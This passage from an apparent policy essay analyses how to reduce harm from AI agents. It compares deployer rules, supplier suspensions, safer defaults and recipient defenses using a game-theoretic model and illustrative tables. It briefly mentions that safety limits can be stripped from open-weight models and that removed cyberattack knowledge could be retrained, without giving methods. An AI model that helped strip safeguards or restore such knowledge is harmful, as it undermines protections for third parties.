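Sebastian Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot published the model itself on 4 November and that by 3 December it led the open-weight models on an independent index. Moonshot can no longer control what people do with their copies. Rescorla notes that further training is fairly cheap once a model exists, so someone could try to teach it the missing material. 葉 reports concerns at a US Senate hearing that users can also strip the safety limits from open-weight models.

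The gap probably matters more for malicious deployers than for careless ones. The most capable open-weight models need specialized hardware, so running one takes effort and money. Someone who doesn't bother to set a spending limit is more likely to use a hosted model. A small model will run on a laptop and could overload a website or pester a maintainer, but it is much less likely to break into a company like Hugging Face.

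Removing knowledge of cyberattacks does little about carelessness in any case. The shopkeeper's agent needs no hacking skills to retry a request too often.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

A safety rule that covers only one party can lead another to spend less on safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a model of two companies. The first builds a general AI model, and the second adapts it for a particular use. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety.

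In the simplest version, the model company brings safety to a level *b*₀, and the second company then raises it to *b*₁. If the model company receives a share *a* of the revenue and *R* is the revenue from each unit of safety, the two profits are:

Model company: *aRb*₁ − *c*₀*b*₀²

Second company: (1 − *a*)*Rb*₁ − *c*₁(*b*₁ − *b*₀)²

The constants *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. The table gives an example with *R* = 2, both cost constants equal to 1, and revenue split equally. Laufer and colleagues usually let the companies bargain over the split.

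| Rule | Safety from model company | Final safety | Model company's profit | Second company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Second company must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Model company must reach 0.6 and second company 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Without any rule, final safety is 1.0. Requiring the second company to reach 0.9 lowers final safety to 0.9. The model company knows that the second company has to reach that level whatever happens, so it stops spending on safety. The second company then does all the safety work, and only as much as the rule requires.

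Regulating both companies avoids this. In the last row, each company spends more than it would have chosen to, but knows that the other will do the same. The product is safer, and both companies earn more than they would without regulation.

Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules for deployers can backfire in a wide range of cases, as long as the model company would pay for some safety without regulation and the deployer makes a profit. The first condition may not hold for harm to third parties. In the model, companies invest in safety because it brings in revenue, but a shopkeeper won't pay extra for an agent that puts less load on competitors' servers. If the model company already spends nothing on that kind of safety, a rule for deployers can't make it spend less.

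Model companies already spend money on protecting outsiders, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or bad publicity. A weak rule for deployers could reduce that spending if it let model companies shift blame to deployers. A law that sets duties for deployers should therefore not reduce their suppliers' duties.

### How the measures compare

The example of 10,000 deployments, 200 of them careless, allows a rough comparison of the measures. All figures for how well a measure works are assumptions, chosen to show how the ranking depends on the relative harm rate.

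- A rule for deployers halves the harm from the 9,800 careful deployments, and the careless ones ignore it.
- Suppliers suspend 60% of the careless deployments, and none returns.
- A safer default halves the harm from 80% of deployments, careless and careful alike.
- Recipients adopt a defense that stops 70% of harm, and 80% of them use it. Harm is spread evenly over recipients.

The table shows how much of the original harm remains.

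| Measure | Relative harm rate 10 | Relative harm rate 50 | Relative harm rate 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that only careful deployers follow | 58% | 75% | 90% |
| Suspending 60% of careless deployments | 90% | 70% | 52% |
| Safer default | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Recipient defense | 44% | 44% | 44% |

At a relative harm rate of 50, for example, total harm starts at 19,800 units. The rule alone reduces it to 14,900 by removing half of the careful deployments' 9,800 units. The suspensions alone reduce it to 13,800 by removing 6,000 of the careless deployments' 10,000 units.

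At a rate of 10, a rule that reaches only careful deployers is far better than suspensions, but it is slightly worse at 50 and much worse at 200. Nobody has measured the rate, so nobody knows which would do more good. The recipient defense and the safer default avoid this problem because they work equally well whoever causes the harm. The recipient defense ranks first in every column only because it is assumed to prevent 56% of harm overall.

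Evasion could easily change this order. At a rate of 50, the suspensions do worse than the rule for careful deployers if more than about 18% of the harm they prevent returns because deployers open new accounts or run models themselves. If half of it returns, 85% of the original harm remains. The safer default also prevents less harm if careless deployers switch it off. If only 30% of them keep it on, 73% of the original harm remains instead of 60%.

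The recipient defense reduces harm less if some of the harm it blocks moves to recipients who don't have it. If half of the blocked harm moves, 72% of the original harm remains, and the unprotected fifth of recipients suffer 2.4 times as much as before. At a rate of 50, the defense does worse than the rule for careful deployers if more than about 56% of the blocked harm moves. At a rate of 10, that threshold falls to 26%.

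Accidental harm should move elsewhere much less than deliberate harm, because the shopkeeper's agent won't look for another server to overload when one blocks it. Against scammers and people who hijack agents, the figures in the table are probably too optimistic.

If the rule, the suspensions and the recipient defense were used together, and each performed as assumed without interfering with the others, about 20% of the harm would remain at a rate of 50.

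The table omits the drawbacks of each measure, including mistakes. Suspending 60% of careless deployments means finding 120 of them. If the same search wrongly flags 1% of careful deployments, suppliers will also suspend 98 of those, and nearly half of all suspended deployments will be careful ones.
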